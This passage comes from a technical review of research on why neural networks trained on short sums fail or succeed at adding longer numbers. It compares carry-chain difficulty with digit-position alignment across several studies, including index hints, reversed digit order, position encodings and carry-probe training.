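Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, avoids such fading by rounding every cell to a whole number after each update. The network has only 321 parameters and was trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, yet it multiplied 4,096-bit numbers perfectly. But Wei tested just 50 random pairs at each length above 16 bits, so the score is weak evidence of how the network handles rare carry patterns.

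Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained cellular-automaton networks to add 8-bit numbers, which are small enough to test exhaustively. They ran two of the networks on all 65,536 pairs; one failed on 7 pairs and the other on 6. The full set includes 128 sums in which a carry travels from the units through all eight columns, whereas a random sample of 64 sums would most likely contain none. Zhechev and Walas also observed the carry moving through the grid as a wave, at about 3.5 updates per column.

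Researchers can't test every pair of long numbers, so they have to choose which hard cases to include. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, report separate scores for random numbers and for numbers made of one repeated digit. They report that the Neural GPU can do binary addition with random numbers of at least 2,000 digits, but with at most 20 digits on the stricter repeated-digit test.

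Sums of repeated-digit numbers still do not test long carry chains, because every column is the same type. In 999 + 999, each column produces its own carry, so every chain has length 1. In 444 + 555, each column would pass a carry along, but no carry ever enters. A network could get both sums right and fail on 999 + 001, where the carry from the last column passes through the other two.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) close this gap with a proof. They trained small recurrent networks to imitate the written steps of schoolbook addition on numbers of up to three digits, and the best networks passed both kinds of test at 5,000 digits. They then extracted a short list of explicit rules from the trained networks and proved that these rules correctly add numbers of any length, however long the carry chain. The proof applies to the networks themselves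 only on the assumption that they keep following these rules on untested inputs.

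## Random and worst-case carries at 50 digits

Zhou and colleagues tested the same transformers on two sets of 50-digit sums, one with random digits and one in which a carry had to cross the whole number. This is close to the test missing from the Neural GPU studies, since it changes the carry chain but not the digit count. They also labelled the digits, which helped the models find the right two to add.

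### Labels for matching digits

Zhou and colleagues trained six-layer decoder-only transformers from scratch, with learned absolute position embeddings. They used one token per digit and drew number lengths uniformly from 1 to a maximum. They padded the shorter number with zeros and gave both numbers one extra leading zero to leave room for a final carry. For each maximum length, they trained 20 models with different random seeds.

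Zhou and colleagues packed several unrelated problems into each 512-token training text and shifted the text by a random amount, so that every learned position got some training. This alone was not enough with plain digits. They trained on numbers of up to 45 digits, and all 20 runs at every training length scored about 0 percent on longer sums.

They then put a label, which they call an *index hint*, in front of every digit. With hints, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes:

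a5 b4 + a3 b7 = a9 b1

After the model writes the label b in its answer, it can find the earlier b's and read the digits after them, 4 and 7. Transformers easily learn this kind of lookup, which uses an attention pattern called an *induction head* to find an earlier copy of the current token and read what came next. The model no longer has to work out where the second number starts or count places from its end.

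If a 50-digit sum needed labels that had never appeared in training, the labels would only replace one extrapolation problem with another. Zhou and colleagues therefore took the labels for each problem from a random stretch of a longer fixed sequence. A two-digit problem might use a and b, or two neighbouring labels from much later in the sequence.

### Easy and hard carries

In the *easy carry* test, the two numbers are random and independent, as in most earlier work. In the *hard carry* test, each sum has the longest carry chain that fits, as in 381 + 619. In a 50-digit sum of this type, the units column generates a carry and the 49 columns above it pass it on, so the answer is always a 1, then 49 zeros, then a units digit from 0 to 8.

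*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) uses "hard carry" differently, applying it to sums like 999 + 999, which have a long carry run but no chain longer than 1.

With index hints, the results at 50 digits were:

| | Easy carry | Hard carry |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward order** | Strong length generalization | None |
| **Reversed order** | Strong length generalization | Most runs perfect once training length passed 40 |

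The top row is the best evidence here that carry chains alone can cause failure. Both tests used 50-digit numbers with the same labels and layout. They differed only in the digits, and therefore in the length of the carry chain. Forward-order models did not fail the random test, so they could find the matching digits in a 50-digit sum.

In the hard test, the chain length also increased much more than the digit count, from about 8 columns to 50, while the digit count went from 45 to 50. The figure of 8 is the estimated longest chain in the roughly five million random sums that a model with a 45-digit limit saw in training. That number of sums is calculated from the training settings and assumes that the model's training texts were full.

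The easy test would not have detected a forward-order model that checked only four columns to the right. Such a model would fail on about 0.2 percent of random 50-digit sums, or on average fewer than one of the 320 problems in each run's test.

### Why reversed order removes the long chain

In reversed order, the model can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. Call that column's digit sum s and its written answer digit r. Only a passing column, where s is 9, leaves any doubt. A carry coming in makes its total 10, so r is 0. Without a carry, r is 9. The rule is therefore:

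carry out = (s is greater than 9) or (s = 9 and r = 0)

More simply, a carry went out exactly when s is greater than r. Either way, the written digit already contains the information that the model would otherwise have to get from the far end of the chain.

Take 25347 + 14658 = 40005, which has three passing columns in a row. Working from the units:

| Digits | Sum | Column just finished | Carry in | Digit written |
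|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 | 15 | none | 0 | 5 |
| 4 + 5 | 9 | sum 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 + 6 | 9 | sum 9, wrote 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 + 4 | 9 | sum 9, wrote 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 + 1 | 3 | sum 9, wrote 0 | 1 | 4 |

If the 8 in the second number becomes a 1, the units sum to 8 and there is no carry. The model then writes 9 in each passing column, and each 9 shows that no carry enters the next column. It writes the 3 last, giving 39998. A forward-order model has to output the 3 or the 4 first, and which is correct depends on digits four columns away.

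In reversed order, a chain of 50 therefore repeats the same short step 49 times, so it is not really a new kind of problem. The step is common in training, because about one column in 20 of a long random sum is a passing column that receives a carry. However, an error can spread. If the model wrote 9 instead of 0 in the hundreds column above, it would treat its own 9 as "no carry" and answer 39905.

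### A short program and a long one

Zhou and colleagues had used a small programming language called RASP-L to predict that reversed order would do better. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, an earlier language whose basic operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. Its programs have no loops or branches and use only small whole numbers. They can compare positions or move to the next one, but cannot do other arithmetic with positions. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out any shorter program that works only on the training inputs.

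Schoolbook addition breaks these restrictions because it needs a loop, reads columns from right to left, and has to find the middle of the problem to know where the second number begins. With index hints, a program can match labels instead. Zhou and colleagues' two addition programs then differ mainly in how they find the carry, which takes three lines of code in reversed order and ten in forward order.

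The three lines are the rule above. The forward program instead gives each column a number by counting, from the left, how many columns so far do not sum to 9. For 25347 + 14658, with a leading zero column, it produces:

| Column sum | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Count** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Passing columns don't raise the count, so each has the same count as the column just above it. For each generating column, the program subtracts 1 from the column's count, here 3, and looks for the first column with the resulting count. The carry lands in that column, whose digits here sum to 3. The program finds it without stepping through the chain, however many 9s lie in between.

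The conjecture also fits the training curves, since models learned reversed order faster than forward order. But Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained networks contain these programs, and cannot predict how far a model will generalize. Program length isn't an exact measure of difficulty for a transformer, because one layer can sometimes carry out several lines of a program.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) later formalized the idea for transformers with learned absolute positional encodings or none, using an idealized model of training and a related language, C-RASP. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), this framework explains why transformers have difficulty extending addition to longer numbers. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) summarizes the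 experiments as showing that transformers tend to generalize on tasks with a C-RASP program and tend to fail on tasks shown to have none. But *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that for C-RASP in general, nobody can compute how long the training inputs have to be. So the theory doesn't explain why the threshold in reversed order was roughly 40 digits.

The addition program in *ALTA* instead keeps a pointer to the current digit of each number and another to the next free place in the answer. In each layer it adds the two digits and the carry, writes one digit and moves all the pointers one column to the left. It needs N + 2 layers to add N-digit numbers, so 50 digits take 52 layers. The network got every sampled sum of 1 to 50 digits right, but its weights came from a compiler rather than from training.

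A network that worked this way would use a layer for every column, even in a sum with no carries. With too few layers, it would fail on all long numbers, and an experimenter could easily mistake that for a problem with unseen positions. The forward-order models of Zhou and colleagues don't fit this pattern. In ALTA's scheme, six layers would handle only four digits, yet these models added random 50-digit numbers.

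*ALTA* also compares trained networks with two programs for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Networks with ordinary training behaved more like a 31-rule program that needs few layers than a 7-rule program that needs many. If the same is true of addition, training should favour shallow ways of finding a carry, even when they take more rules. Another option is to let the depth grow with the problem. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trains networks that repeat the same layers as many times as a problem needs. On a set of tasks that included addition, these networks extended to longer inputs better than the baseline methods did.

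### Training on long chains

A forward-order program exists, so Zhou and colleagues thought better data might get a model to learn it. They used balanced carry sampling, which makes every carry-chain length from 0 to the length of the first number equally likely. They placed the chain at random within the first number and chose a second number that would produce it.

Balancing makes long carry chains far more common in the training data. With 40-digit numbers, about half of the balanced problems have a chain of 20 or more columns, compared with about one in a billion billion random sums of that size.

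After this training, forward order generalized strongly to 50 digits, on hard carries as well as easy ones. Zhou and colleagues plot the median of 20 runs for maximum training lengths of up to about 40 digits, so both the digit count and the longest chains in the test were new. The earlier failure in forward order was therefore not due to a limit of the architecture. Six layers can be enough for a 50-column chain, so the network was not moving the carry up one column per layer.

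It is less clear that these models learned to find the start of a chain. Suppose a model uses only the next six columns, and all six sum to 9. In random training data, a carry follows such a run about half the time, so the model can't do much better than guess. In balanced data, such a run is almost always part of a deliberately built chain, and every such chain begins with a generating column, so assuming a carry would be right nearly every time. It would also be right on every hard carry problem, because they all contain a real carry.

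A model using this shortcut would pass both tests, so detecting it would require matched pairs such as 381 + 619 and 381 + 618. The forward RASP-L program gets both sums right. Under the conjecture, a model would tend to learn that program if it is the shortest one that fits the data, but the published scores do not show which method the models used.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) later compared the two orders by chain length. Its models trained first on sums of up to 10 digits and then, over ten rounds, on their own answers to problems of up to 19 digits. The test had at least 500 sums for each chain length. Reversed-order models stayed nearly perfect at every length, while forward-order models fell to 80 percent when the carry crossed all 20 columns. That is still far better than the forward-order models in Zhou and colleagues'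 random training, although both groups had rarely seen long chains. The self-improved models may have learned a more general rule, but a habit of assuming a carry after a row of 9s could also raise their score on this test.

### What the labels do not control

Index hints reduce the position problem but don't remove it. Zhou and colleagues also tried rotary encoding and found worse length generalization across the tasks they tested, including addition with hints. If the hints had made position irrelevant, the choice of encoding should not have mattered much.

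A 50-digit sum still differs from the training problems in several ways. Because every digit has a label, the two digits of a column are 103 tokens apart, compared with at most 93 when training stops at 45 digits. Each number also uses 51 labels, counting the one on the extra zero, compared with at most 46 in training. Even if training covered every label and every position in the text, it never required the model to keep so many labels in order within one problem. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), which reuses the labels to reach 100 digits, draws them from a set of 102.

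The model also has to end its answer at the right point. Zhou and colleagues studied this with a simpler task, counting from one number to another, and found that models trained on short sequences tended to end long answers too early. Something similar might explain why reversed order didn't do well on the 50-digit hard test until training length passed 40. The carry step is the same at every length, so these failures more likely came from the extra digits than from the longer chain.

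None of this explains why forward-order models succeeded on the easy test and failed on the hard one, because both tests had the same distances, number of labels and stopping point. But the extra length could have made it harder for these models to find the nearest column that isn't passing.

The hard test can't separate the effects of sequence length and carry-chain depth, because its carry chains are always as long as its numbers. A better check would give 30-digit hard sums to the models trained on random sums of up to 45 digits, so that only the length of the carry chain would be new.

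## Two studies that put digit alignment first

Two 2024 studies treat finding the right digits as the first obstacle to adding longer numbers, but they disagree about carries. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues at Google DeepMind (not the Zhou group that ran the 50-digit tests) conclude that carrying is not a major obstacle. Sabbaghi and colleagues blame both positional structure and complexity, which they measure by how far a carry cascades. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the models answer. The DeepMind models write one digit at a time, units first, while Sabbaghi and colleagues' model produces every digit at once.

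### From 40 digits to 100

Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with 25 million parameters on 30 million random sums of 1 to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98 percent of 100-digit sums exactly right. These models used reversed digit order, index hints (labels that mark matching digits), and two methods for handling unfamiliar positions.

One method was a relative position encoding called FIRE, which adds a learned amount to each attention score. That amount depends on the distance between two tokens divided by the position of the query token, with both on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the sum is. The other method was to number the tokens randomly in training, keeping their order but drawing from a range larger than any test would need. Five tokens might get the numbers 3, 17, 18, 40 and 95. With rotary encoding,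 no position encoding or a third alternative, even the best runs got visibly worse beyond 60 digits.

The length of the training numbers made a large difference. The chain lengths in this table are estimates from the size of each training set:

| Longest training numbers | Training sums | Longest chain likely in training | Digits reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 120 million | 8 | 10 |
| 20 digits | 60 million | 9 | 25 |
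| 30 digits | 40 million | 9 | 45 |
| 40 digits | 30 million | 9 | 100 |

The training sets had very similar carry chains, because the sets with shorter numbers contained more sums. Even chains of 5 or more were only about twice as common in the 40-digit set as in the 10-digit one. Yet the length limit rose from 10 digits to 100 as the training numbers got longer. If unfamiliar chains had set the limit, all four models should have failed at similar lengths, so the rise is strong evidence that digit positions set it.

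### Adding the digits next door

The errors at 11 digits support the same explanation. Models trained on up to 10 digits without index hints often summed digits next to the ones they should have summed. Carry chains can't account for this, since an eleventh digit raises the share of random sums with a chain of 2 or more only from 35 to 38 percent.

Yongchao Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the alignment problem by writing each pair of matching digits side by side, so the model no longer had to search for the second digit. It still failed on longer sums, but the errors moved to neighbouring places in the answer. The model apparently had the right pairs but failed to identify which one came next.

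Index hints were also necessary for long numbers within the training range. Without them, models with FIRE or no position encoding did poorly on 40-digit sums even after training on sums of that length.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

The 98 percent figure comes from the best run, and the others varied widely. Ten models with FIRE were trained on the same data in the same order but started from different random weights. All ten fitted the training data almost perfectly and got sums of the lengths used in training right, yet their accuracy on longer sums ranged from near zero to near perfect. In another 15 runs, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders and found that both affected accuracy on longer sums. That accuracy also rose and fell during a single run.

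Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) studied this variation with hundreds of seeds. They trained models with reversed digit order, index hints and rotary encoding on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them at 40. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that generalized well and one that did poorly. The groups also appeared in an error measure that doesn't require the whole answer to be right, so exact-match scoring alone did not produce them.

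Random 40-digit sums have almost the same carry chains as random 35-digit sums, so good and bad runs probably differed in how they handled the extra positions. One-layer models were perfect at the training lengths but never generalized, even when Zhao and colleagues made them wider. Successful runs first appeared at three layers.

A single run can therefore make a training method look much better or worse than it is. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) reports less variation between seeds than earlier work, but still a significant amount. Its transformers also reached 98 percent at 100 digits, but they wrote out the intermediate steps. After adding a column, the model copied the rest of the problem and wrote down the carry and the answer so far. The next digits to add were always the last ones in the newest copy, and the model could read the carry directly instead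 of working it out from a carry chain.

### What a split by carries can detect

Yongchao Zhou and colleagues tested whether carries caused the remaining errors by dividing the errors into those with and without a carry. The two groups were about the same size, and the researchers concluded that carrying was not a major obstacle to length generalization.

The split must be by column, because practically every random 100-digit sum has a carry. About half the columns in a long random sum receive a carry, so the groups should be about equal if carries made no difference. But about 90 percent of those carries come from a generating column immediately to the right, 9 percent from chains of length 2, and 1 percent from longer chains. A model could therefore get every long chain wrong without noticeably changing the balance between the groups.

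The test sums contained no unfamiliar chains either. Suppose all 30 million training sums are random and divided evenly among lengths of 1 to 40 digits. The expected number of chains of each length is then:

| Chain length | In 30 million training sums | In 1,000 random 100-digit tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 237,000 | 44 |
| 5 or more | 22,000 | 4.3 |
| 6 or more | 2,100 | 0.43 |
| 9 or more | 1.8 | 0.0004 |
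| 10 or more | 0.17 | 0.00004 |

The longest chain in training was therefore probably 9 columns. The chance that 1,000 random 100-digit sums contain a longer chain is about 1 in 24,000. For a test with 1,000 sums at every length from 41 to 100 digits, the chance is about 1 in 600. In the 1,000 sums at 100 digits, the longest chain was most likely 5 or 6 columns, and the models had seen thousands of chains that long.

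The high score is some evidence about shorter chains, since a model that is wrong on fewer than 20 of 1,000 sums must get more than half of the 44 or so chains of 4 or more right. Reversed order is another reason to expect few carry errors, because a long chain only repeats a step that is common in training. The conclusion about carries may well be correct for these models, but it doesn't apply to models that must find a carry before writing the digits below it. A 16-layer model with 268 million parameters did worse with FIRE than the six-layer one, but this doesn't show that extra layers are useless for long chains, because the reversed order and the random tests both left the extra layers little carrying to do.

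### Forward order beyond 60 digits

In the same study, models that wrote in forward order with FIRE and index hints generalized about as well as reversed-order models with rotary encoding, but their accuracy fell beyond 60 digits. Here Yongchao Zhou and colleagues do suggest that carrying had become too hard for the models' capacity.

That is plausible, since forward order does require looking along the chain, but a fixed limit on chain length would not produce a drop that starts at 60 digits. A model that failed only on chains of 4 or more, and failed on all of them, would score about 98 percent at 40 digits, 97 percent at 60 and 96 percent at 100. If it also failed on every chain of 3, it would score 84 percent at 40 digits, so the problem would already have appeared at the training lengths.

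Something else must get worse as the numbers grow. The model may have more trouble finding the nearest column that isn't passing when there are more columns to search, or it may start to confuse the digits themselves. Splitting the results by chain length at 40, 60 and 100 digits would help tell these apart. Carrying would be the problem if only the longer chains got worse, but alignment would be the more likely cause if sums without any passing columns got worse too.

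Later work makes a basic lack of capacity a less likely explanation. The self-training method in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* also worked over 60 rounds of forward addition, with six-layer models that had 14 million parameters and no position encoding. Accuracy stayed above 98 percent at 70 digits, as long as the researchers discarded suspiciously short answers. Unlike the DeepMind models, these models were trained on each new length. The result shows that a smaller network can do forward addition past 60 digits. Because the test again used random sums, it does not show that the network can handle long carry chains at that length.

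### Carrying as a memory for one bit

The best models' remaining errors at 100 digits followed no obvious pattern and were spread across the whole answer. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90 percent of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues suggest that these errors may be *attention glitches*, Liu and colleagues' term for sporadic failures of attention to look up exactly the right item.

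In the flip-flop task, a model has to remember the last bit written. For addition, that bit is the carry. Generating columns set it to 1, absorbing columns set it to 0, and passing columns leave it unchanged. In 163247 + 521755, the columns from right to left are generating, passing, passing and then three absorbing, so the bit goes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. If the last digit of the second number is 1 instead of 5, the units column sets the bit to 0 and it stays 0 throughout.

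The flip-flop test with 10 percent "ignore" instructions matches the share of passing columns in a random decimal sum, while the test with 98 percent is more like a long carry chain. Training on random sums covers the low share well but includes few long chains.

Training on rare sequences helped more than any other remedy. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on a mix of sequences with 10, 90 and 98 percent "ignore" instructions, errors fell sharply on all three kinds of sequence, and 6 of 25 runs made no detectable errors. More data of the original kind, longer training and larger networks helped much less. Results also varied between seeds and within runs, as they did for 100-digit addition.

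For the DeepMind models, though, a failed digit lookup is a more natural explanation than a glitch in remembering the carry. With reversed order, they don't have to search back along a chain, but they still have to find two digits by their labels, in a text that grows from about 250 tokens at 40 digits to about 600 at 100. Liu and colleagues point out that attention can become diluted as a text gets longer, with too much weight going to irrelevant tokens. Occasional lookup failures of this kind would affect columns with and without carries about equally, which fits the split.

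However, an isolated wrong digit doesn't show whether the model missed a carry or read the wrong input digit. A missed carry into a column usually changes only that column's digit, unless the column is passing, as one in ten are. The size of the error would be more informative. A missed carry leaves a digit exactly one too low (or 9 instead of 0), while reading the wrong input digit could change the answer by any amount.

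In *Understanding Attention Glitches with Threshold Relative Attention*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues trace flip-flop failures to two weaknesses. Attention cannot fully remove irrelevant tokens, and learned preferences for certain positions can give these tokens weight, especially at distances that never occurred in training. They designed a form of attention to address both weaknesses and used it to show that they underlie the failures. The same weaknesses could also disrupt the search for a carry in forward addition.

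### An encoder trained on five digits

Sabbaghi and colleagues studied a harder form of carrying. They used an encoder, a transformer in which every position can read the whole input. It produced all the answer digits at once, so it could not use digits it had already written to work out the next carry. The network had six layers and trained on 100,000 random sums of up to five digits, padded so that matching digits were always the same distance apart.

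With absolute positions, accuracy collapsed at six digits. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove a simplified version of this failure for a task that has no carries at all. Each output combines the input at the same position with its two neighbours:

y_i = α⟨θ, x_i⟩ + β⟨θ, x_(i−1)⟩ + β⟨θ, x_(i+1)⟩

Here ⟨θ, x⟩ is a single number calculated from an input x, and α and β are fixed weights. Training uses only the first few positions and fills the rest with zeros, so the vectors for the unused positions have no effect on the training error. Weight decay, a common training setting that gradually shrinks weights, then reduces those vectors to zero. When those positions later contain real inputs, the model outputs zero there. With relative positions, what the model learns in the first few positions also works in the others.

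Shifting the training sums to the left by adding zeros gave the absolute-position model practice at every place, but the model still got only 81 percent of ordinary 10-digit sums right, compared with 99.7 percent of the shifted sums. It was least accurate on the units digit, at 90 percent, compared with 98.8 percent on the third digit. No carry enters the units column, so those mistakes cannot be carry errors. In training, digits in the highest places had always come with zeros in the units, and the model had apparently learned to rely on that pattern.

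With relative positions and ordinary training, the encoder could add much longer numbers. Its accuracy fluctuated widely during training and declined slowly as the test sums approached 50 digits. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose the best version using a small set of longer sums, so the longer lengths were not completely held out. At 50 digits, accuracy dropped suddenly for a separate reason. All the training sums had padding between the plus sign and the second number, but 50-digit numbers filled the space and left none. The model had learned to depend on that padding, so this failure is not evidence about carries. A wider layout would have kept some padding at 50 digits.

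Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute the slow decline to sums with longer cascades. A control experiment gives some support to this. When they removed carries from the task, the same kind of model had no difficulty with longer numbers, so it must have been able to find the matching digits. But chains longer than those in training are far too rare to explain a visible decline:

| Chain length | Among 100,000 random 5-digit sums | Share of random 50-digit sums |
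|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | About 17,000 | 91% |
| 3 or more | About 1,350 | 19% |
| 4 or more | About 90 | 2% |
| 5 or more | 4 or 5 | 0.2% |
| 6 or more | None | 0.02% |

Sabbaghi and colleagues make a similar calculation and find that cascades of up to 4 cover 99.8 percent of random 50-digit sums. They remark that the harder cases hardly affect average performance, which is hard to reconcile with blaming those cases for the decline. If accuracy fell by more than a couple of percent, most of the errors must have been on chains of 3 or less, which the model had seen many times in training. The model may have carried less reliably in longer numbers, or occasional carry errors may have added up over more columns.

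The number of layers is unlikely to be the reason for the decline on random sums. Even if the encoder moved carries up only one place per layer, it would usually need few layers to do so, because the longest carry chain in a random 50-digit sum averages only about 2 columns. The encoder also cannot have been adding one column per layer, as the program in *ALTA* does. That program shows that short sums can contain all the necessary rules. A version reduced to the rules needed for sums of up to three digits still works at any length, provided the network has relative positions and enough layers.

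### Harder short sums

Because random tests reveal so little about long chains, Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested 40-digit sums grouped by cascade length. They compared three training sets of 100,000 sums, all with at most five digits. The first was random. The second was balanced, with equal numbers of sums for each cascade length, including about 16,000 with a cascade of 5, the longest possible. The third was half random and half balanced, with about 8,000 cascades of 5.

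Models trained on the sets with more long cascades were more accurate on long cascades in 40-digit sums, including some cascades longer than 5. The mixed set did best at most cascade lengths. Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that easy sums are more useful for learning where the digits are, but that learning to carry requires hard sums.

This is good evidence that carrying was a separate problem. Changing the carries in training changed the results, even though the training numbers never got longer and the test numbers always had 40 digits. The gain also shows that the model trained on random sums had not reached the limit of what six layers could learn. As with balanced training in the 50-digit tests, some of the gain might come from a tendency to predict a carry after a row of 9s.

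For carry chains longer than 5, the effects of carries and positions are harder to separate. Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that a model with relative positions learns to read digits at a fixed set of distances. If no training sum requires reading more than five columns to the right, nothing in training teaches the model how to use a digit six columns away. A chain of 6 is then both a longer chain and an unseen distance. Training on 10-digit numbers with chains capped at 5 wouldn't fix this, because no sum would require reading further. The model would have to learn to pass the carry along in stages, or get practice with those distances from another task.

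### Practising the two skills on longer numbers

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers on reversed addition with up to 16 digits, together with two related tasks with up to 32 digits. In one task, the model added each pair of digits and ignored the carries. In the other, it marked where the carries occurred without writing the sum. Unlike models trained only on addition, the best runs could then add numbers well beyond 16 digits, often up to the length they could handle in the related tasks.

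Addition did not improve when the longer task was to copy the first number from an addition problem, so exposure to longer inputs was not enough. The copying task filled the same positions with digits, but it never required the model to match digits from two numbers or work out a carry.

Success again depended on the random seed, and accuracy between 17 and 32 digits fluctuated during training. Cai and colleagues also trained the digit-adding and carry-marking tasks together, so the gain could have come from either. Repeating the experiment with each task separately would show whether practice at matching digits is enough. If it is, carrying over the short chains in random sums probably needs no extra practice at the new lengths. Long chains would need a separate test, since random 32-digit sums rarely contain them.

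## Training on all two-digit sums and testing on three digits

The simplest way to test positions alone is to leave a sum unchanged and alter only how it is written. Shintani did this in 2026 with very small GPT-style transformers. They trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which between them contain every single-column rule. The tests then approached three-digit addition in steps, each adding one difficulty. The strings below are examples of each step:

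| Test | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums | 47+38=085 | Nothing |
| The same sums in three-digit layout | 047+038=0085 | The layout |
| Three-digit sums, no carry into the hundreds | 234+412=0646 | Real hundreds digits |
| Three-digit sums, carry into the hundreds | 274+451=0725 | A carry added to real hundreds digits |
| Three-digit sums, carry into the thousands | 674+851=1525 | A carry out of the hundreds |

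### The same sums with extra zeros

A model with learned absolute positions scored 0.920 exact match on the two-digit sums, but only 0.0008 when the same sums were written in three-digit layout, with leading zeros. Carries can't explain the drop, because 047 + 038 has the same carry in the same column as 47 + 38, which the model had trained on.

The layout does change where everything is. In 47+38=085, the fourth token is the tens digit of the second number. In 047+038=0085, the fourth token is the plus sign, so a model that learned to read a digit from position 4 will no longer get one. The equals sign also moves from sixth place to eighth, and the longer string adds positions 10 to 12, which the shorter one doesn't have.

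The Neural GPU that Price and colleagues tested with 99 extra zeros did better, probably because it has no separate weights for each position. It still multiplied most pairs of single digits correctly.

Training on both layouts was the only remedy that helped much, raising the score in three-digit layout to 0.4426. It also made the model worse at the original layout, perhaps because such a small network couldn't easily store two sets of positions. Since the model had been trained on the three-digit layout, the 0.4426 score isn't really a measure of extrapolation.

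### Position schemes that work elsewhere

Shintani also tried several other position encodings, and all scored near zero in the new layout. These were simplified versions of published methods, so their failure is only weak evidence against the originals. The originals can extrapolate, as the relative positions of Sabbaghi and colleagues did from five digits to nearly 50.

*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives all the units digits in a problem one position vector, all the tens digits another, and so on. Its best models, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got up to 99 percent of 100-digit sums right. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar scheme. Its one-layer models trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, and the median run got more than 95 percent of 200-digit sums right.

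Both studies started the numbering at a random point during training, as with index hints, so each position vector was trained on digits from many places. The training numbers also varied in length, so the third place of an answer held ordinary digits in some problems and only a carry in others.

Training on two-digit numbers alone provides no such variety of lengths, whatever the position scheme. The range of training lengths also made a large difference in Cho and colleagues' results. Their models trained on up to 10 digits reached 70 digits, and those trained on up to 20 reached 135. Both studies wrote the answer with the units digit first and tested random sums, so their scores are weak evidence of how models handle long carry chains.

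### A hundreds digit that is only a carry

After training on both layouts, the model still scored zero on the first two kinds of real three-digit sums and 0.0072 on those that carry into the thousands.

Shintani's explanation is that the model learned to treat the hundreds digit of the answer as a *carry flag*. In a two-digit sum, that digit is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 if it doesn't. A model that applies the same rule to 274 + 451 will write 1 in the hundreds place, because 7 + 5 produces a carry, although the correct digit is 7. For 234 + 412, it will write 0 instead of 6.

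To check this, Shintani compared the *logits* of the two digits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the flag digit minus that of the correct digit. A margin of 5 already makes the flag digit about 150 times as likely as the correct one, and the margins here were far larger. Shintani then trained some models on extra examples aimed at this mistake, called carry probes. Other models got a matching amount of extra data without the probes, to make sure that more training alone wasn't the remedy. The results cover five random seeds:

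| Training | Margin with no carry into the hundreds | Margin with a carry into the hundreds | Margin with a carry into the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra data | +288.0 | +98.9 | +238.8 |
| Matched extra data | +335.9 | +101.7 | +271.5 |
| Carry probes | −109.9 | −105.2 | −30.1 |

The probes reversed the preference in all three cases, while the other extra data strengthened it slightly. The probes also raised the share of answers with the top two digits right to 69, 56 and 31 percent on the three tests. With the matched extra data, the share never exceeded about 2 percent.

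Another detail in the scores fits the idea that the models write the carry flag as the hundreds digit. If two three-digit numbers don't carry into the thousands, the hundreds digit of their sum is at least 2, so a flag of 0 or 1 is always wrong. The flag is right by accident when the hundreds digits sum to exactly 10, because the correct digit is then 0 without an incoming carry and 1 with one. Such sums always carry into the thousands, and the test with that carry was the only one on which models without extra data got the top two digits right more than a tiny fraction of the time, in about 4 percent of sums.

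Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, had predicted this kind of failure from theory. They argue that a transformer with absolute positions, trained on n-digit numbers a and b, learns the function

(a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ)

which drops every input digit above the nth. With n = 2, this turns 274 + 451 into 74 + 51 = 125, which has the carry flag in the hundreds place.

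Xu and colleagues tested the prediction with six-layer transformers and 100,000 random sums per training set. Models trained on four- or five-digit numbers learned the digits in the places covered by training, but their accuracy dropped sharply just above those places and was near zero further up. These models wrote the units digit first, so the failure isn't limited to models that write the highest digit first. The numbers were also padded with zeros, so an unfamiliar top place can cause failure even without the kind of layout shift that Shintani tested.

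For models with relative positions, Xu and colleagues' theory predicts much rarer failures. Such a model should go wrong only when the carry depends on a run of at least n − 1 passing columns, which for n = 5 affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 columns. If that is right, the two rival explanations apply to different models: unseen positions make models with absolute positions fail on almost every longer sum, while carry chains eventually limit models with relative positions. But Xu and colleagues rely on other groups' experiments for the relative case, and the slow decline of Sabbaghi and colleagues' encoder suggests that real models make more mistakes than the theory predicts.

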